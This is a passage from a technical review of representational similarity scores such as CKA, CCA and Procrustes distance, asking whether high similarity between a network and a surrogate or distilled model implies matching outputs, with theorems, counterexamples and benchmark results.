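When the weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ are perturbed by noise $\Xi_1$ and $\Xi_2$, $W_2\Xi_1x$ adds an average error proportional to $\|W_2\|_F^2$, $\Xi_2W_1x$ adds one proportional to $\|W_1X\|_F^2$, and $\Xi_2\Xi_1x$ adds the same amount whatever the weights are. With suitably scaled noise, the sum of these errors is the quantity that minimum-representation-norm solutions minimize. Making the hidden activations ten times larger and the readout weights ten times smaller doesn't change the noiseless outputs, but it makes any given error in the readout weights change the outputs ten times as much. Requiring the network to be as robust as possible to weight noise therefore forces it to have a particular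 similarity matrix.

Good performance on new data does not constrain hidden representations in this way. Braun and colleagues derive the solutions that do best on any given second dataset and find that these also permit arbitrary hidden representations. They suggest instead that shared representations arise where training favors small weights, for example through explicit regularization. Their theory describes the set of solutions but not which of them gradient descent finds.

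They also simulate measurements of a network as it moves among equivalent solutions. A linear decoder fitted to the initial hidden activations soon fails, although the network's outputs never change. Linear regression from one network's activations to another's fits slightly better on average when the two compute the same function, but the type of solution affects the fit more than the function does.

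Nonlinear networks still have much of this freedom, though less than linear ones, because an arbitrary $Q$ does not pass through a nonlinearity. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged) to classify handwritten digits. They then optimized the weights so that the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted class of every training image stayed the same. This preserves only the predicted classes, and only on the training set. But they could also scramble the similarity matrix without changing the input-output function, for example by adding neurons with zero outgoing weight.

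In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) show that, for networks with one nonlinear hidden layer, every function-preserving change in their catalog affects the hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features, or by reversing one of these operations. Surrogate B is an example of adding a feature.

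Their demonstration uses XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Gradient descent on networks with two ReLU neurons found six different solutions, which fell into two families that solve the task with different functions. Similarity matrices from opposite families were nearly uncorrelated. Theiss and colleagues then took a solution from one family, added a neuron with zero readout weight, duplicated it and rescaled the copies. This left the function unchanged but moved the similarity matrix close to that of the other family. An ignored feature can therefore hide a real match, as it does in surrogate B, and it can also make a network look like one that computes a different function.

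As in the linear case, choosing the network with the smallest norm removes the ambiguity under certain conditions. The geometry of that network's representations then weights each feature by its contribution to the function, which is what we want a similarity score to measure.

### A proof that similarity is sufficient

Surrogate C gets every answer wrong despite perfect scores on CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance. Almudévar and Ortega's theorem that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity may therefore seem surprising.

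The explanation is that their definitions compare information, not geometry. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the task's correct answer, and $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ two representations. The conditional mutual information $I(X;Z_2\mid Z_1)$ measures how much $Z_2$ reveals about the input to someone who already knows $Z_1$. In these terms, the two definitions given earlier are:

$$\text{representationally similar:}\quad I(X;Z_2\mid Z_1) = I(X;Z_1\mid Z_2) = 0$$

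$$\text{functionally similar:}\quad I(Y;Z_2\mid Z_1) = I(Y;Z_1\mid Z_2) = 0$$

If the answer $Y$ is a deterministic function of the input $X$, the theorem follows quickly, because two representations that contain the same information about $X$ must contain the same information about anything computed from $X$, including $Y$. The converse fails because the representations may differ in information about $X$ that doesn't affect $Y$.

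Applied to the three surrogates, the definitions give sensible results:

- Surrogate A is not representationally similar to the original, whatever its CKA, because nobody can recover $h_2$ from it. The theorem makes no promise about it.
- Surrogate B has extra information about the input, so it is not representationally similar either, but it is functionally similar. It shows why the condition is not necessary.
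- Surrogate C is similar in both senses, since $-h_2$ and $h_2$ carry the same information.

So the theorem is correct about surrogate C, even though the surrogate never agrees with the original through the frozen readout.

Mutual information is hard to estimate and gives credit for information that no realistic network could extract. Almudévar and Ortega therefore move to usable information, which counts only what a chosen family of maps can extract, such as all linear maps with an offset. Representational similarity then becomes the share of variance in one representation that the best map in the family can predict from the other. Functional similarity becomes a ratio of accuracies from model stitching, in which a small trained map $s_{12}$ converts $Z_1$ into something that the second network's readout $h_2^{\text{out}}$ can use:

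$$S(Z_1\to Z_2) = \frac{\text{accuracy of } h_2^{\text{out}}\circ s_{12}}{\text{accuracy of } h_2^{\text{out}}}$$

Each score is the lower of the values for the two mapping directions. Surrogate A shows why one direction is not enough. A map from the original to A only has to discard $h_2$, and A's readout then performs exactly as well as it did before. A map from A to the original would have to reconstruct $h_2$ from activations that carry no information about it. The same asymmetry arises between layers of one network. The intermediate layers can map an earlier layer to a later one, but if they discard information, there may be no map back.

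Almudévar and Ortega tested the theorem on 58 image models across 14 architectures, trained on six datasets from handwritten digits to ImageNet, for a total of 12,459 comparisons between pairs of layers. They counted a pair as functionally similar if the accuracy ratio was above 0.95. As the variance explained approached 100%, so did the share of functionally similar pairs, for each of three families of maps. Many pairs with low variance explained were also functionally similar.

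The first of these results is partly an empirical fact about trained image models. The theorem covers only perfect similarity, so it doesn't rule out cases like surrogate A, where the best linear map predicts 99% of the original's variance but the accuracy ratio is 0.5. Such failures must be rare in the networks tested, presumably because the features those networks need for classification account for a fair amount of their variance. All the comparisons were between networks of the same broad type (convolutional with convolutional, fully connected with fully connected), and none involved transformers or language.

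The accuracy ratio can be above 0.95 even when far fewer than 95% of the answers agree. If a network is right 80% of the time on its own and 77% of the time with stitched activations, the ratio is 0.96. If the two versions make their mistakes on different inputs, they disagree on 43% of all inputs.

Functional similarity also depends on the task. Almudévar and Ortega prove that functional similarity on a detailed task implies functional similarity on any coarser version of it. They checked this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images with 100 classes grouped into 20 superclasses. With the same networks and representations, similarity was higher on the 20 superclasses than on the 100 classes, apart from rare exceptions that they attribute to optimization noise. A surrogate that matches the original network on a coarse task may therefore not match it on a finer one.

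### Frozen and refitted readouts

The conflict between these results comes down to what happens after the activations. Let $R$ be the original representation, $\hat R$ the surrogate's, and $W$ the weights of a linear readout. If the readout is frozen, the two networks produce the same scores for every class when

$$\hat R\,W = R\,W$$

If one may refit the readout, it is enough that some other weights $W'$ satisfy

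$$\hat R\,W' = R\,W$$

Surrogate A fails both conditions, surrogate B meets both, and surrogate C meets only the condition for a refitted readout. Putting a trained stitching map in front of a frozen readout has much the same effect as refitting the readout, because the map can turn $-h_2$ back into $h_2$. Almudévar and Ortega keep the readout fixed but always allow a trained stitching map.

If two layers of equal width, with no redundant neurons, have a perfect CCA score, a refitted linear readout can reproduce the original's outputs exactly. A perfect score on CKA or Procrustes distance gives the same guarantee, but near-perfect scores do not, as surrogate A shows.

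All three similarity scores are unchanged by reflections, so even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the surrogate and the original produce the same outputs through a frozen readout. For example, if the surrogate's activations are the original's multiplied by −1, the similarity is still perfect, but every class score from a linear readout without an offset changes sign, and the top-ranked class becomes the lowest.

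This failure is unlikely in a sparse autoencoder, because training penalizes the squared distance between $\hat R$ and $R$ in the original coordinates, and a reflected copy would have a very large error. Surrogate A's failure is more realistic, because its squared error is only 1% of the variance, and an autoencoder with a limited number of active directions may well use them for larger features instead. Splicing tests for both failures directly.

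Refitting the readout shows whether the necessary information is still present, which is a reasonable test for a distilled student that has its own readout. However, a refitted readout may get the answer from features that the original's readout never used. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ had been correlated, a new readout could have estimated $h_2$ from surrogate A's copy of $h_1$, and agreement would have risen above chance even though A had no copy of $h_2$.

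A similarity measure can also include the readout. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, do this for models whose last step multiplies the final representation by one vector per class or token, as most language models do. They show that CCA can find perfect similarity between two models' representations, and between their class vectors, even when the output probabilities differ. This is because CCA fits a separate linear map to each, and the two maps need not be compatible. They instead use the class vectors of both models to calculate the linear map that should connect the representations, then measure how far the representations depart from it. They prove that this distance is zero exactly when the outputs are identical, provided there are more classes than dimensions and the vectors are in general position.

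The same reasoning shows the mismatch in surrogate C. C has the same readout as the original, so the identity should map one representation to the other, but C's representation is $-h_2$ instead of $h_2$.

### Do matching outputs force similar activations?

Braun and colleagues show that networks with identical outputs can have very different hidden layers. The final representation, just before the class vectors, is more constrained. As described earlier, if two networks' output probabilities are all exactly equal, their final representations must match up to an invertible linear map. Near equality does not guarantee this, as Nielsen and colleagues proved in their 2025 paper with a construction that applies to any confident classifier.

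In these models the score for class $y$ is the dot product of the input's representation with the class vector $g(y)$. Suppose all the class vectors have the same length $\rho$, and each input's representation is closest in angle to the vector of its correct class. Shuffling the class vectors among the classes, and moving each cluster of inputs along with its class vector, gives another model. "Truck" might be next to "ship" in one model and next to "horse" in the other. For some shuffles, no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

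As $\rho$ grows, both models come to put almost all their probability on the correct class, so it hardly matters which wrong class gets most of the remainder. In a simulation, the KL divergence between the two models fell from 0.89 at $\rho=3$ to 0.0001 at $\rho=18$, even though mean CCA between their representations never rose above 0.001.

Something similar happened when they trained two image classifiers with two-dimensional final representations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one network and between automobiles and horses in the other. Their test losses were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18), and mean CCA was 0.55. The example shows that equally good networks can have different representations, but not that networks with nearly identical outputs can, because the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1.

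KL divergence misses the difference because it weights each class by its probability. The 2026 paper by Nielsen and colleagues replaces it with the logit distance, the root mean squared difference between the two models' raw class scores (after centering them), which gives unlikely classes the same weight as likely ones. A small logit distance does imply similar representations:

$$\text{mean CCA} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m}$$

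Here $m$ is the dimension of the representation and $\mu_m$ is the smallest of the variances of the class scores along the $m$ directions in which they vary. $\mu_m$ appears because a small error can wipe out a feature with small variance, which is also why surrogate A fails.

A small KL divergence gives a bound too, if every class has a probability of at least $\tau$, but a very weak one:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \;\le\; \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}$$

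With 50,000 possible tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes the factor in front of the KL divergence at least 23 million. To guarantee a squared logit distance under 1, the divergence would have to be below about 0.00000004, which is far lower than any surrogate of a language model achieves.

The practical cost shows up in distillation. Nielsen and colleagues trained teachers on synthetic pictures of birds from 33 classes, where each picture also had one of 33 attributes such as a crest color. They then trained students of the same architecture on the teachers' class probabilities or class scores alone, and tested whether a linear classifier could read the attribute from the final representation:

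| | Accuracy on bird class | Accuracy on attribute | Mean CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on squared logit distance | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing would score 0.03 on the attribute. So the KL-trained student classified birds slightly better than its teacher but had lost nearly everything else one could read from the teacher's representation. Anyone who used this student to find out whether the teacher represents crest color would get the wrong answer.

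However, the students trained on logit distance also had a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimize that divergence. Part of the gap may therefore come from logit distance being easier to optimize, rather than from KL divergence as a target. The experiments used small models, and Nielsen and colleagues leave language models for future work.

### Minimal solutions to hard tasks

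All the counterexamples so far rely on some kind of slack: ignored neurons, redundant copies, unconstrained stretching or classes with negligible probability. *Contravariance Theory* proves that the hidden layers of two networks with no slack must match closely.

In the theory, two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map with an offset turns one network's activations, measured before the nonlinearity, into the other's. They are strongly aligned if individual neurons match one to one, apart from rescaling. Under weak alignment, a neuron in one network can normally correspond to a mixture of neurons in the other. But if two ReLU networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, every neuron whose nonlinearity the task uses must have a counterpart in the other network. A ReLU neuron produces a kink in the next layer's activations at the inputs where it switches from off to on. An invertible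 linear map cannot remove a kink, so the other network must have a neuron that switches at the same inputs.

In this theory, a task is hard if solving it requires many used neurons. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and every network of that design needs at least 800 used neurons to solve the task, then at least 80% of the layer's neurons must match.

Another theorem shows that if two networks of equal depth are weakly aligned at their last layer, and no layer contains redundant neurons, then every earlier layer must be strongly aligned. The exceptions form a set of measure zero in the space of possible weights. Under these conditions, output agreement would be good evidence of a shared internal computation.

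It is uncertain whether real networks meet these conditions. The paper leaves open whether trained networks are minimal in the required sense and whether training steers weights toward the exceptional set. A version of the theorem covers approximate agreement, but its error bound multiplies together one constant for each layer between the layer in question and the output, and the paper does not calculate these constants for any real architecture. In a deep network, the bound could easily be too loose to be informative. For transformers, the theory predicts matching neurons inside the MLPs but only weak alignment in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

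Even where the theory applies, CKA may not show the match. The paper gives a pair of networks that both compute the same sum of two equally strong, uncorrelated features. One has $M$ copies of the first feature and a single copy of the second. The other has a single copy of the first and $M$ copies of the second. Each network divides the outgoing weight among the copies, so the outputs are identical, and a linear map converts either hidden layer into the other without error. Their CKA is

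$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{2M}{M^2+1}$$

The CKA score is 1 for a single copy, 0.8 for two, 0.2 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred. The networks in this example are not minimal, since one copy of each feature would be enough. Removing the duplicates and putting the remaining features on the same scale before computing CKA returns the score to 1.

That correction requires knowing which neurons are redundant, and redundancy is to be expected with surrogates because their width usually differs from the original's. Distillation usually produces a narrower network, while a sparse dictionary can have hundreds of times as many directions as the layer it describes. At most one of the two networks is then likely to be minimal, but the theorems that guarantee alignment require both networks to be minimal.

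## How well similarity scores track behavior in trained networks

The counterexamples so far prove that networks with a high similarity score can still produce different outputs, but most of them were built by hand. Trained networks might rarely behave like surrogate A or C. To find out, researchers take many pairs of trained networks, measure representational similarity and some difference in behavior for each pair, and check whether the two are correlated.

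### Ranking networks by similarity and by behavior

Ding and colleagues proposed a general form of this test in 2021. It needs a distance $d$ between representations and a measure of behavior $f$ that gives each representation a number, such as an accuracy. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a set of representations that differ in some respect, such as layer depth or random seed.
2. Choose the one with the highest accuracy as the reference, $A$.
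3. For every other representation $B$, compute $d(A,B)$ and $|f(A)-f(B)|$.
4. Report the rank correlation between the two lists.

The correlation is 1 when representations farther from the reference always differ more from it in accuracy, and 0 when the distance does not help predict the accuracy gap.

In many of the tests, $f$ is the accuracy of a probe, a linear classifier trained on a fixed network's activations. A probe is a refitted readout, so it has the same limits as other refitted readouts.

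Before computing any correlations, they ran two simpler checks on BERT. The first was the deletion test described earlier, which removes principal components from the last layer until the measured change exceeds that caused by a new random seed. Linear CKA reached this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, a probe's accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance reached the threshold at about 85% of components, with accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%.

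PWCCA did badly on the second check, however. It placed layer 7 of one BERT farther from layer 7 of another copy than from any other layer in its own network, so the random seed affected the distance more than several layers of processing did. CKA did better, placing the two copies of layer 7 closer to each other than either was to layer 4 or layer 10.

The rank correlations (Spearman's) are as follows. PWCCA is missing for the image networks because they had more units than inputs.

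| What varies | Behavior | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: layer and seed | Probe accuracy on film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: deleted components and seed | Probe accuracy on film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonym stress test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
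| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical stress test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet: layer and seed | Probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| ResNet: seed | Accuracy on corrupted photographs (CIFAR-10C) | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The HANS result is the most encouraging one for predicting behavior from activations. HANS is a set of sentence pairs on which models fail if they rely on shared words to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The 100 fine-tuned networks did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on one part of HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues computed the distances between the networks' activations on ordinary sentences only, and these distances still correlated with the accuracy gaps on HANS.

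On the two stress tests and the corrupted photographs, all the scores did poorly. One reason they suggest is that accuracy varied less there than on HANS. This matters for any correlation of this kind. Suppose that differences in behavior are the sum of a part proportional to the distance, with standard deviation $s$, and an independent part due to everything else, with standard deviation $n$. The (ordinary) correlation is then

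$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+n^2}}$$

If $s$ is twice $n$, the correlation is 0.89. If the networks become more alike, so that $s$ shrinks to a quarter of $n$, the correlation falls to 0.24, even though the relationship between distance and behavior has not changed. The correlation of 0.9 for BERT's layers is therefore compatible with the near-zero correlations for seeds. A score can distinguish an early layer from a late one without helping to choose between two similar networks.

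All these tests use differences in accuracy, a poor stand-in for functional agreement, since equally accurate networks may make their mistakes on different inputs.

### Comparing the outputs themselves

Yellapragada's (2020) master's thesis at New York University, *Are the proposed similarity metrics also a measure of functional similarity?*, directly compared the outputs of networks of seven architectures trained on CIFAR-100. Across pairs of trained networks, the correlation between linear CKA and the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the outputs was −0.75, so pairs with more similar features tended to have more similar outputs. But pairs with the same CKA could have quite different divergences. Untrained networks did not fit the pattern because they give every class about the same probability, so their outputs hardly diverge.

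The relationship was tighter when Yellapragada compared a fully trained network with earlier checkpoints of itself. CKA rose and divergence fell in a nearly straight line as training went on, though the slope seemed to depend on the architecture. In another experiment, where agents learned to cross small grids to reach a goal, correlations between CKA and divergence ranged from −0.46 to −0.92 depending on the grid sizes used for training and testing, and the slope of the best-fit line varied more than fourfold. A CKA of 0.8 for a single surrogate therefore does not imply any particular level of divergence, even if the two measures correlate strongly within another set of networks.

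The thesis also includes a counterexample made from real networks. Two cat-versus-dog classifiers shared frozen, pretrained layers, and each used a different part of the resulting features. One learned from correct labels and the other from flipped labels. CKA between their features was 0.99, but the rank correlation between their outputs was as low as −0.95, and the readouts caused all of this disagreement.

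### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, ran a much broader comparison of similarity scores. (Klabunde is also the first author of the survey quoted earlier.) Their benchmark applies 24 scores to 14 architectures and seven datasets. The architectures include image classifiers, language models from BERT to the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, and graph networks, which classify the nodes of a network such as papers linked by citations. There are six tests:

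| Test | What a good score should do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Rate two networks as less similar the more their accuracies differ |
| Output difference | Rate two networks as less similar the more their individual predictions differ |
| Label randomization | Separate networks trained on correct labels from those trained on partly or wholly random ones |
| Shortcut affinity | Separate networks by how far their training data let them rely on a planted clue, such as a colored dot that gives away the class |
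| Augmentation | Separate networks by how heavily the training data were distorted |
| Layer monotonicity | Rate neighboring layers as more similar than distant ones |

The output-difference test bears most directly on functional agreement. For each combination of architecture and dataset, Klabunde and colleagues took ten networks that differed only in their random seeds. They correlated each similarity score with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the networks' outputs, and separately with the share of inputs on which the top predictions differed. Varying only the seed rules out other explanations, but it also makes the test hard because the networks in each set are so alike.

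The following correlations with Jensen–Shannon divergence were reported for one example per domain. The signs are set so that a positive number means more similar representations go with more similar outputs.

| Score | Graphs (GraphSAGE on Flickr) | Language (BERT on film reviews) | Vision (ResNet18 on ImageNet100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
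| RSA | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| SVCCA | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| PWCCA | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |
| Jaccard similarity (overlap of nearest neighbors) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Soft correlation match (pairs up correlated neurons) | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.45 |

PWCCA's correlation of −0.32 means that copies of BERT with higher PWCCA similarity tended to have *less* similar outputs. Correlations with accuracy differences were generally weaker, and for CKA they were 0.27, −0.06 and 0.36.

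Small gaps between scores in this table mean little, because ten networks make only 45 pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, a correlation near zero would have a standard error of about 0.15. They are not independent, because each network appears in nine of them.

The graph example is also unusually favorable to CKA, because its correlation of 0.58 with Jensen–Shannon divergence is the highest among all ten combinations of graph architecture and dataset. The lowest was −0.25, and the average was 0.19. CKA's correlation with the share of differing predictions ranged from −0.21 to 0.53. Orthogonal Procrustes was no more dependable, with correlations with Jensen–Shannon divergence ranging from −0.15 to 0.70.

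No score was best for all three types of data. Over all six tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and 11th for graphs. When output differences matter most, Klabunde and colleagues recommend Jaccard similarity for vision, RSA for graphs and, for language, distance correlation, which compares the distances between inputs in the two networks. Preprocessing also affected the results. Dividing each representation by its overall size before computing Procrustes distance raised the correlation from −0.18 to 0.63 in the graph example but lowered it from 0.49 to 0.40 in the BERT example.

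The scores often did better where training had made the networks behave very differently. CKA separated the shortcut groups perfectly in the graph and vision examples, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 1.00. For BERT the area was only 0.38, compared with about 0.29 for random guessing among three groups of five networks. So CKA can barely register even a deliberate difference in what networks rely on.

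The benchmark's prediction-based tests use only the last hidden layer, and each network has its own classifier on top of that layer. Klabunde and colleagues point out that these tests therefore cannot show whether a difference in outputs comes from the representations or the classifiers. The benchmark includes no surrogates. Unlike differences in the last hidden layer, errors in a surrogate for a middle layer pass through many later layers, which may amplify or remove them before they reach the output.

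Another way to test a score is to keep the networks fixed and vary the inputs. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) compared networks separately on the ImageNet photographs where their predictions agreed and on those where they disagreed. Scores that compare representations as a whole were higher where the predictions disagreed, which is the opposite of what one would expect.

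### Larger differences between networks

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, got much higher correlations than ReSi. They compared 19 vision models, including convolutional networks, transformers and some untrained networks with random weights. For each of 20 image datasets, they trained a linear readout on each model's activations and compared the resulting predictions in several ways, such as whether two models made errors on the same images and whether they confused the same classes. They then correlated the table of representational similarities between models with the table of behavioral similarities:

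| Score | Average correlation with behavior |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Linear predictivity measures how well a regression can predict one network's activations from the other's. Bo and colleagues think it tracks behavior poorly because it is too flexible. For example, a trained network's activations can predict an untrained network's quite well, although the two behave nothing alike. CCA allows similarly flexible maps between activations. The scores that tracked behavior best were those that preserve the overall geometry of the activations.

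The correlation Bo and colleagues found between similarity scores and behavioral measures is better evidence about agreement than a gap in accuracy, because many of the behavioral measures compare the models image by image. But much of the correlation may come from the untrained networks. Bo and colleagues measured how well each score separates pairs of models by whether they are trained, using $d'$, the gap between two group averages in units of their typical spread. Procrustes had an average $d'$ of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear predictivity. The behavioral measures also separated trained from untrained models well, but they barely separated convolutional networks from transformers. A score that only distinguished trained networks from untrained ones would therefore correlate with behavior in this test. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they looked at coarse distinctions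 and leave subtler ones, such as differences in initialization, for later work. The correlations in ReSi are low on those subtler distinctions.

The readouts are also new, so the result applies more to a distilled student than to a surrogate inserted before a frozen readout.

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) links CKA to how language models behave when they play games together. The study covered all 276 possible pairings of 23 open-weight models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, including each model with a copy of itself. Separately from the games, the researchers measured similarity by running both models on the same texts, computing linear CKA between every layer of one and every layer of the other, and averaging the results.

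More similar pairs of models cooperated better. In one game, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner had to guess the secret word. Correct guesses rose by about 66% from the least to the most similar pairs. Payoffs also rose with similarity in a game about contributing to a shared pot and in one about splitting a dollar. In four writing and brainstorming tasks, more similar pairs produced fewer distinct ideas, with no clear change in quality. These trends held after Potter and colleagues controlled for differences in general ability. In a separate analysis of factors such as model size, model family and whether the two models were identical, CKA was the strongest predictor.

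CKA can therefore carry information about behavior, even between models with different architectures and training data. But models can cooperate successfully without functional agreement. Two models can split a dollar perfectly by asking for 30 and 70 cents. The study's closest measure of agreement is the gap between two models' numerical choices, which Potter and colleagues treated as an alternative explanation for the results. In the shared-pot and dollar games, CKA still predicted payoffs after they controlled for this gap. In a third game, where each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess, the gap predicted the scores and CKA no longer did.

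The lowest CKA among all 276 pairs, 0.106, was between the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. It would be surprising if two sizes of the same model were the least alike in behavior, so this result raises doubts about what the similarity scores mean. A few extreme activations can dominate CKA and may have caused the low score.

### Changing CKA without changing the behavior

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how strong that effect can be. Take a layer's centered activations $X$ for $n$ inputs. Leave a fraction $\rho$ of the inputs, the set $S$, where they are, and move all the others the same distance $c$ in the same direction. Call the result $X_c$. As $c$ grows, linear CKA between the two versions approaches

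$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA}(X,X_c) = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\left\|\mathbb{E}_{x\in S}[x]\right\|^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}\left[\|x\|^2\right]}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X}$$

The middle factor compares the average position of the unmoved inputs with the typical size of an activation vector. $\mathrm{PR}_X$ is the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension that also appears in the formula for CKA under shuffling.

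The limit arises because, after a large enough move, nearly all the variance in $X_c$ lies along one direction, which only separates the inputs that moved from those that didn't. CKA then measures how much of the variation in the original activations follows the same split into two groups, which is usually very little.

The outputs stay the same if every neuron in the next layer has weights orthogonal to the direction of the move, because the weighted inputs to those neurons don't change. This is also why the large extra neuron in surrogate B had no effect on its outputs, since the readout gave it zero weight.

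The most striking case is a single outlier. Once the activations are centered, moving one input away from all the others is equivalent to moving all the others away from it, so $S$ can contain just one input. The first factor is then $1/(n-1)$. With 10,001 inputs, a participation ratio of 100 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the mean, the limit is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\cdot 1\cdot\sqrt{100} = 0.001$$

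A frozen readout, whatever its weights, would give the same answers as before on the other 10,000 inputs, so agreement would be at least 99.99% even with a CKA close to zero. But in this example, the outlier has to move roughly 40 times the typical length of an activation vector before CKA falls even to about a half.

Outliers can also make CKA too high. If the original and the surrogate share the same extreme outlier, that input's entry dominates both Gram matrices, and CKA is close to 1 however differently the two networks represent the other inputs. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that found something like this in practice. The late layers of very wide or deep networks had high CKA with each other because of a few dominant inputs.

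One test of the theorem used the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. Linear boundaries fitted between the ten classes classified about 91% of the images correctly. Whole classes of activations were then moved, one at a time, in a direction that did not cross the boundaries. CKA between the original and altered activations dropped quickly toward zero, while the same linear classifier still got more than 90% of the images right.

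In these tests, Davari and colleagues edited the activations by hand. They also retrained whole networks to have whatever CKA values they liked. Their target was the CKA map, a table $M$ whose entry $M_{ij}$ is the CKA between layers $i$ and $j$ of one network. Researchers often use such maps to describe how a network divides up its processing. The retraining minimized

$$L_{\text{distill}} + \lambda\sum_{i,j}\ln\cosh\left(M_{ij}-M^{\text{target}}_{ij}\right)$$

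The first term keeps the outputs close to those of the network before retraining, and the second pulls the map toward the target. $\lambda$ was adjusted during training and lowered whenever accuracy fell too far.

The original network classified 85.9% of test images correctly. Making its first and last layers as similar as possible reduced this to 85.4%. Making all the layers similar gave 85.5%, and making them all dissimilar gave 85.4%. Making the map of similarity between layers look like a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot gave accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. Some other changes reduced accuracy more. Minimizing similarity between all layers reduced it to 84.3% when similarity was measured using CKA with an RBF kernel, and in a vision transformer it fell from 88.7% to 85.2%.

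To see how the retraining did this, they plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers had all become similar. Part of a single class had moved far from everything else. This is the kind of change the theorem describes, although the training objective did not specifically require it.

The networks in this experiment kept their accuracy, which is weaker evidence of functional agreement than keeping their predictions would be. Two networks with accuracies of 85.9% and 85.4% could disagree on as many as 28.7% of the images. The actual figure is probably much lower, because the distillation term penalizes differences in output, but accuracy alone cannot establish that. The maps also compare layers within one network, so the changes in them show that some representations changed, but not how low the CKA between the old and new versions of any one layer became.

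Another of their experiments concerns scores that are too high. They compared three versions of a CIFAR-10 network: one trained normally, one trained to memorize random labels, and one with random weights. In the first layers, CKA between the normal network and each of the other two was fairly high. But the filters in these layers looked very different, and linear probes showed that their features were not equally useful for classification.

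Davari and colleagues recommend using several similarity scores together rather than abandoning CKA. They say that some of the problematic transformations may not occur in many applications, but they call for particular caution when one does not know or control how a model was produced, as with pretrained models downloaded from the internet. Consistent with this advice, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that a variant of CKA can deviate significantly from functional similarity measured by stitching.

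### What carries over to surrogates

Most of these experiments compared networks that weren't trained to resemble each other, and none replaced part of an original network with a surrogate. Surrogates differ from the networks tested in ways that could strengthen or weaken the correlation between similarity scores and behavior.

The frozen readout should make similarity scores track behavior more closely. In the experiments of Yellapragada and of Klabunde and colleagues, two networks could have similar activations but give different answers because their classifiers differed. Splicing removes this cause of weak correlations, but distillation does not.

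Similarity scores will probably track behavior less well when the candidates span a narrow range. Someone choosing a surrogate usually has several versions trained on the same layer, perhaps with different dictionary sizes or numbers of active directions, and all of them may resemble the original closely. Choosing among them is more like comparing networks trained from different seeds than comparing trained networks with untrained ones. A low score may show that a surrogate's training failed, as long as the score is not due to a few outliers. But a CKA of 0.98 rather than 0.97 does not imply that a surrogate agrees with the original more often.

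Training can make CKA a better or worse guide to a surrogate's behavior, depending on the objective. If the objective includes CKA, a surrogate can improve its score without bringing its outputs closer to the original's, much as the retrained networks' CKA maps changed while their accuracy hardly moved. The easiest gains would come from high-variance directions, because CKA weights them so heavily. A squared-error objective, the usual one for sparse autoencoders, rules out many of the other failures. Moving a single activation 40 times the usual distance would add a very large error, so a surrogate trained this way is unlikely to create an outlier that makes CKA misleadingly low. However, the original may have outliers of its own, and training on squared error pushes a surrogate to copy them. CKA would then be high even if the surrogate represented ordinary inputs badly. Recomputing the score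 without the most extreme inputs takes little compute and can check for this.

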